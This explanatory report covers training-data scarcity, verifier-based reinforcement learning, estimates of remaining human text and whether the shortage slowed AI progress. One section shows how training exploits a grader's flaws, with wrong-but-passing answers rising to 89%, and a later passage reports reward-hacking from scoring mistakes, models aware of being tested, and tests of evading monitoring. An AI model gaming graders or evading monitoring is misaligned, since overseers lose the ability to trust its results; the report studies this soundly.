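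The supply of suitable problems can limit this kind of training. A model learns most from problems it solves about half of the time, and nothing from those it always or never solves. As the model improves, some problems that were too hard become useful, while others become too easy. In early tests, Khatri and colleagues raised the asymptote by removing problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. A fixed collection will eventually contain only problems that are too easy or still too hard.

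Problems can be reused more times than pretraining text, however. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed but repeated smaller sets of problems more often. Using each problem 25 times did no clear harm, but using it 100 times led to overfitting. Repeating problems is probably safer than repeating text because the model writes new attempts each time. New problems can also extend the supply, as AlphaProof's variants did.

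### When training exploits a grader's mistakes

A faulty verifier can do more damage as training continues, because the model learns to produce whatever the verifier accepts. Suppose a model starts with three kinds of answers:

- 20% are correct, and the grader accepts 95% of them.
- 79% are ordinary mistakes, and the grader accepts 2% of them.
- 1% are wrong answers that always fool the grader.

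If each round of training reproduces the mixture of answers that the grader accepted in the round before, the results are:

| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Wrong answers that always pass | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 22% |
| 2 | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 50 | 61% | 39% | 97% |
| 100 | 11% | 89% | 99% |

The grader's score keeps rising while the true success rate rises and then falls. As with repeated filtering, developers need a separate test without the grader's flaw to know when to stop.

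A check can also be accurate but too narrow. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning, and whether a second model could use that reasoning to check the answer. Training that rewarded correct answers did not guarantee either property, though on some tasks, such as advanced geometry, it tended to produce both. A developer who wants sound reasoning as well as correct answers therefore needs to check the reasoning too.

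### Fields without an exact check

No program can reliably decide whether an essay is insightful or a business plan is wise. Developers can have another model grade such work much more cheaply than an expert could. An imperfect grader can still help, as in the earlier matrix experiments, but the filter there accepted every right answer, and the model did not learn to exploit the filter's mistakes. A model-based grader may give higher marks to a confident style or share the misconceptions of the model being trained, and training then strengthens those faults. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the judge ended up rejecting nearly everything when it trained on its own verdicts.

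Human experts can also provide guidance. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare training data for health questions. This can improve a model's answers, but progress then depends again on how much experts know and how much time they have.

Training on mathematics might also improve reasoning in fields where answers are harder to check, but the evidence so far is mixed. Tan and colleagues found only small gains in coding and science after training on mathematics, and larger models became worse at logic puzzles. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, the models' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. These tests also had known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about work that is harder to check, such as essays or business plans.

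### Which ceilings can move?

A model's scores can level off during a training run even when combining its saved versions would raise them further. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) combined the parameter changes from two saved versions of the same model. Without further training, the combined model scored 54.2% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 50.8% for the best of 19 saved versions. That difference is only four answers out of 120, but the combined model's average accuracy over nine mathematics benchmarks was also 2.1 points higher than that of the stronger of the two versions.

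Better pretraining can also raise the limit. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that, for chess models with 20 million parameters, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher asymptote for reinforcement learning. As the total training budget for a model of this size grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. Human text therefore still affects how well a model can perform after a given amount of training on checked, self-generated data.

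Other limits would remain with any recipe. A model cannot do better than perfect play in chess, and training on verdicts alone cannot teach it to distinguish two answers that always receive the same verdict. A problem may also be solvable in principle but need more attempts than anyone can afford. With unlimited compute, a model could learn from a success rate of one in a trillion, but a developer who can pay for only a million attempts will almost certainly see no successes.

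## How much human text is left, and has the shortage slowed AI progress?

Most experiments on scarce data used between 100 million and a few billion tokens. The largest developers train on trillions, so whether they face the same limits depends on how much human text exists and how fast they are using it up.

### Counting the tokens

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024, started with the part of the web that search engines index. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token:

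250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three inputs are uncertain. When Villalobos and colleagues simulated many plausible combinations of them, the median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to train on. From earlier experiments with filters, they judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. They then adjusted the total upwards because developers can repeat text, and assumed that repetition multiplies its value by at most five. If a developer keeps a fifth of the indexed web and repetition triples its value, the effective stock is:

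510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 306 trillion tokens

This example comes close to the published estimate. In their summary of the revision, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That total includes the value of repeating text, so the number of unique tokens is much smaller, about 100 trillion in the example.

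### When would developers use it all?

Training sets for notable language models grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, when the largest typically had around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection based on compute. If a model has D training tokens and D/20 parameters, as Chinchilla did, then:

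compute = 6 × (D/20) × D, so D = √(20 × compute/6)

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would therefore use about 408 trillion tokens. They expected developers to reach that level of compute in 2028, their median date for full use of the stock. Their 80% range was 2026 to 2032.

That range is narrow, even though estimates of the stock differ tenfold, because demand grows so quickly. If demand rises 2.4-fold a year, twice as much text lasts only ten months longer, and ten times as much lasts about two years and seven months longer.

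The date also depends on how many tokens developers use per parameter. They would use the whole stock by 2027 at five times the Chinchilla ratio, or by 2025 at 100 times the ratio. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained at about ten times the ratio.

A 2022 forecast that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024 was wrong. It estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Meta then trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated collections, and that models could train on the same text several times with little harm.

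### How much text do recent models use?

The largest disclosed training sets are still far smaller than 300 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released three months later, used 15.5 trillion. The scenario in which developers would use the whole stock by 2025 therefore did not come true for those that publish their figures.

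OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the size of their training sets secret, but compute gives a clue. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The compute formula then gives a rough upper limit on the tokens each model processed:

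| Tokens per parameter | Tokens processed with 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18 trillion |
| 200 | 58 trillion |
| 2,000 | 183 trillion |

Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models train at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, which corresponds to the last row. Even at that ratio, most of these Claude models would have processed fewer than 300 trillion tokens, counting repeats. Models that used more compute, at Anthropic or elsewhere, may have come closer to the limit.

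Compute for these models also grew more slowly than the forecast assumed. Villalobos and colleagues cited estimates of about 5 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, according to Fortune (2024). Three more years of that growth would have taken the largest runs to about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 30 times what most of the 2026 Claude models used. In the same Chinese report, Kaplan attributes the slower growth to better algorithms, which he says have become the main source of gains. They may therefore have postponed the shortage by keeping training runs smaller, so that the runs needed less text.

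### Restricted, private and machine-written text

Some of the text on the web is unavailable to developers. In 2024, the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, found that website owners had used their instructions to crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) to put about 5% of C4's text fully off limits within a single year, including 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. These restrictions mainly affect new text, because earlier copies of many pages are still in archives.

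Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms together hold around 1,000 trillion tokens of private text, and messaging services hold about the same amount. Using all of it would delay the limit by only about a year and a half. Doing so would also violate the writers' privacy, and competing companies control different parts of the text. Pictures offer the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens and video about 1,350 trillion, which Villalobos and colleagues also considered too little to prevent a shortage.

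Paying people to write more would be expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Machines write far more cheaply. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, and some of this kind of text ends up on the web. In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), researchers found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of the pages that had appeared since ChatGPT's release and were in a July 2026 sample. Pew Research Center drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web by Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive, and ran a detection program on them. The table gives the share of all sampled pages with significant signs of AI writing or editing, whatever their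 age:

| Date of snapshots | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| First half of 2024 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| First half of 2026 | 9.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The program flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it may also wrongly flag about 1% of later pages. The samples probably contain too few pages from sites that require payment or a login.

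This trend makes new human text harder to find, but developers can still use archived pages from before ChatGPT's release. Slower growth in human text also has little effect on the forecast date. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that doubling the web's annual growth from 10% to 20% for a decade would add only about as much text as one year's growth in demand. Human text is harder to find on recent subjects, such as a new programming language, because everything about them was written after ChatGPT's release.

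### What forecasters expected

Few prominent forecasters expected a shortage of text to stop AI progress. In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling. Semafor reported that by April 2024, Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla had become more optimistic because a wider range of data seemed useful. OpenAI's Sam Altman thought the shortage would not matter much if AI could generate useful synthetic data.

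Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the problem more seriously in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He warned that simply training larger models on more web text could soon run into serious problems. But he expected developers to get past this "data wall" with methods such as synthetic data, self-play and reinforcement learning, and he thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

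Two months later, Epoch AI published an analysis of whether scaling could continue to 2030. Its researchers concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by then, and that electricity and chip production were likely to run short before data did. This was partly because they counted images, video and audio as well as text.

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, said in a December 2024 talk that the field had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet, and that pretraining as people knew it would end. He did not say when. He named AI agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers a question as possible successors.

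Villalobos and colleagues had also expected developers to find ways around the shortage, although they thought progress after 2030 would need new methods. They calculated that with the stock fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before those gains levelled off near the finite-data limit.

By December 2026, the predictions that progress would continue had been mostly accurate. Sutskever was right that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning would become much more important, but pretraining did not end. It is too early to judge the forecasts for 2028 and 2030.

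### Did pretraining stall?

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly fell for several years, then began falling about seven times as fast in early 2026. The slow years could suggest a shortage of human text, but the human web did not suddenly grow in 2026, so a shortage cannot have been an absolute barrier. Raschka takes the figures as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau.

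An explanation that does not involve data fits the timing well. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points to reports that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI solved its technical problems, applied the accumulated research all at once and then used compute that it could not exploit before. gw thinks other explanations have to do better than this one, but does not claim that it is certain.

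Anthropic's loss did not show the same long pause. It fell from 0.313 for the first Claude, in March 2023, to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024. It then stayed level for two more models before falling again. The table uses figures that 机器之心 reports from Anthropic's charts, except for the November release date of Claude Fable 5.2, which comes from Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It also gives each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

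| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The companies measured loss on different text, so only the trends are comparable. If developers had come close to the finite-data limit, one would expect the trends to flatten at the end, but neither does. The trends don't rule out a milder effect, in which the loss would have fallen faster with more human text.

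Another weakness of OpenAI's measurements is that they used held-out code from the company's own software. Its newer models may simply have trained on more code, which is also easier to generate and test than most writing. Measurements of other companies' models suggest that this matters less than it seems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured 19 models with downloadable weights on recent web text, code and other material, and the models' losses on the three were strongly correlated.

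### What text-prediction loss leaves out

These figures were published as part of a debate about how to slow AI development safely. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits based on perplexity and not pass a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity reflects a broad range of abilities in a single measure and, unlike benchmarks, does not run out of hard questions. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

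Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

For judging progress, the most important limitation of loss is that it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, such as those between GPT-4o and o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no change in loss. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

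A company could also make its loss look worse without making its finished product worse. For example, it could lower the learning rate differently at the end of pretraining, or train on an objective other than predicting the next token. The company would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers do not pay for a low loss.

Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with very heavy reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a scoring mistake in one can teach a model to get high scores in ways nobody intended. In Anthropic's automated tests of four related models, the ones with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, partly because the strongest model also showed the most awareness that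 it was being tested. He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models, including tests of whether they can evade monitoring.

Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress the loss leaves out. His 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and he predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models with downloadable weights improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so:

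6.9/13.3 ≈ 52%

About half of the improvement (95% range: 35% to 75%) therefore came without better prediction of text. Ivanov doubts whether the figure applies to closed models such as Claude and GPT. Some of the models he studied may also have been trained on outputs of stronger closed models. Such training can raise a capability score after pretraining without any new method.

### Faster progress where answers are easy to check

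If checked data has made up for the shortage of human text, progress should be fastest in fields where a program can judge the answers. Mathematics fits this prediction. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, contains research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to Latent Space, an AI engineering publication.

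Epoch AI also tests models on work its staff normally do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. People grade the results as they would a colleague's. In an earlier attempt to automate one researcher's job, the AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

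In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two have similar scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

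The contrast is weak evidence that checking matters. A score of 65% for research work is not comparable to 65% on a mathematics test, because the tasks and grading are so different. Staff work also requires a model to gather context and use several tools, which can cause failures even if each part of the task is easy to check. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, so a benchmark score can rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

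AI is also improving quickly at work that is hard to check. Anthropic's best result rose by 17 points between October and November, while OpenAI's did not change. There were only two rounds, so some of that difference could come from the choice of tasks or from the graders.

Results can also differ between fields where answers are easy to check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, a record at the time. On the software engineering index it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A verifier lets developers train models on checked attempts, but they still have to choose how much of this training to do in each field.

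When reasoning models arrived in 2024, progress sped up on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined. The exception was WeirdML, where a model must submit working code within five attempts and without outside tools. Although a program can check that code, reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such restricted conditions, which may be why progress did not speed up.

### Data, compute or method?

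Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of better data and better models by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public training set. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and training set, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per run, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains are independent, as they mostly seemed to be, the total is:

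12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44

Most of the data's effect probably came from its quality. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations needs only about 6 billion tokens. The 2019 training set already had about 9 billion, so the much larger size of the newer sets made little difference to runs of this size. The newer sets' main advantage was better selection, for example with programs that predict which pages will improve a model. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to choose text than about the effects of a shortage.

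The results may also differ for large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs carefully selected text because it has limited capacity, while a large one can benefit from almost any useful text. Some methods also work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for a change to a model's design that saves 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Small experiments would then underestimate the method's benefit in large runs.

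Progress in the leading models is harder to explain because several things changed at once. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, developers increased reinforcement learning, let models write out longer reasoning and used more compute on each answer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that each company may have sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, method would have mattered more than the supply of human text, which was much the same for both companies.

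Even a perfect record of each company's spending would not fully separate the three causes. For example, a developer who uses compute to generate and check a million proofs gets more data, and a better search method would have produced more proofs with the same compute. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, although they expect that AI companies use it widely. They warn that if its benefits are small, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, because developers can improve a fixed collection of human text only so far.
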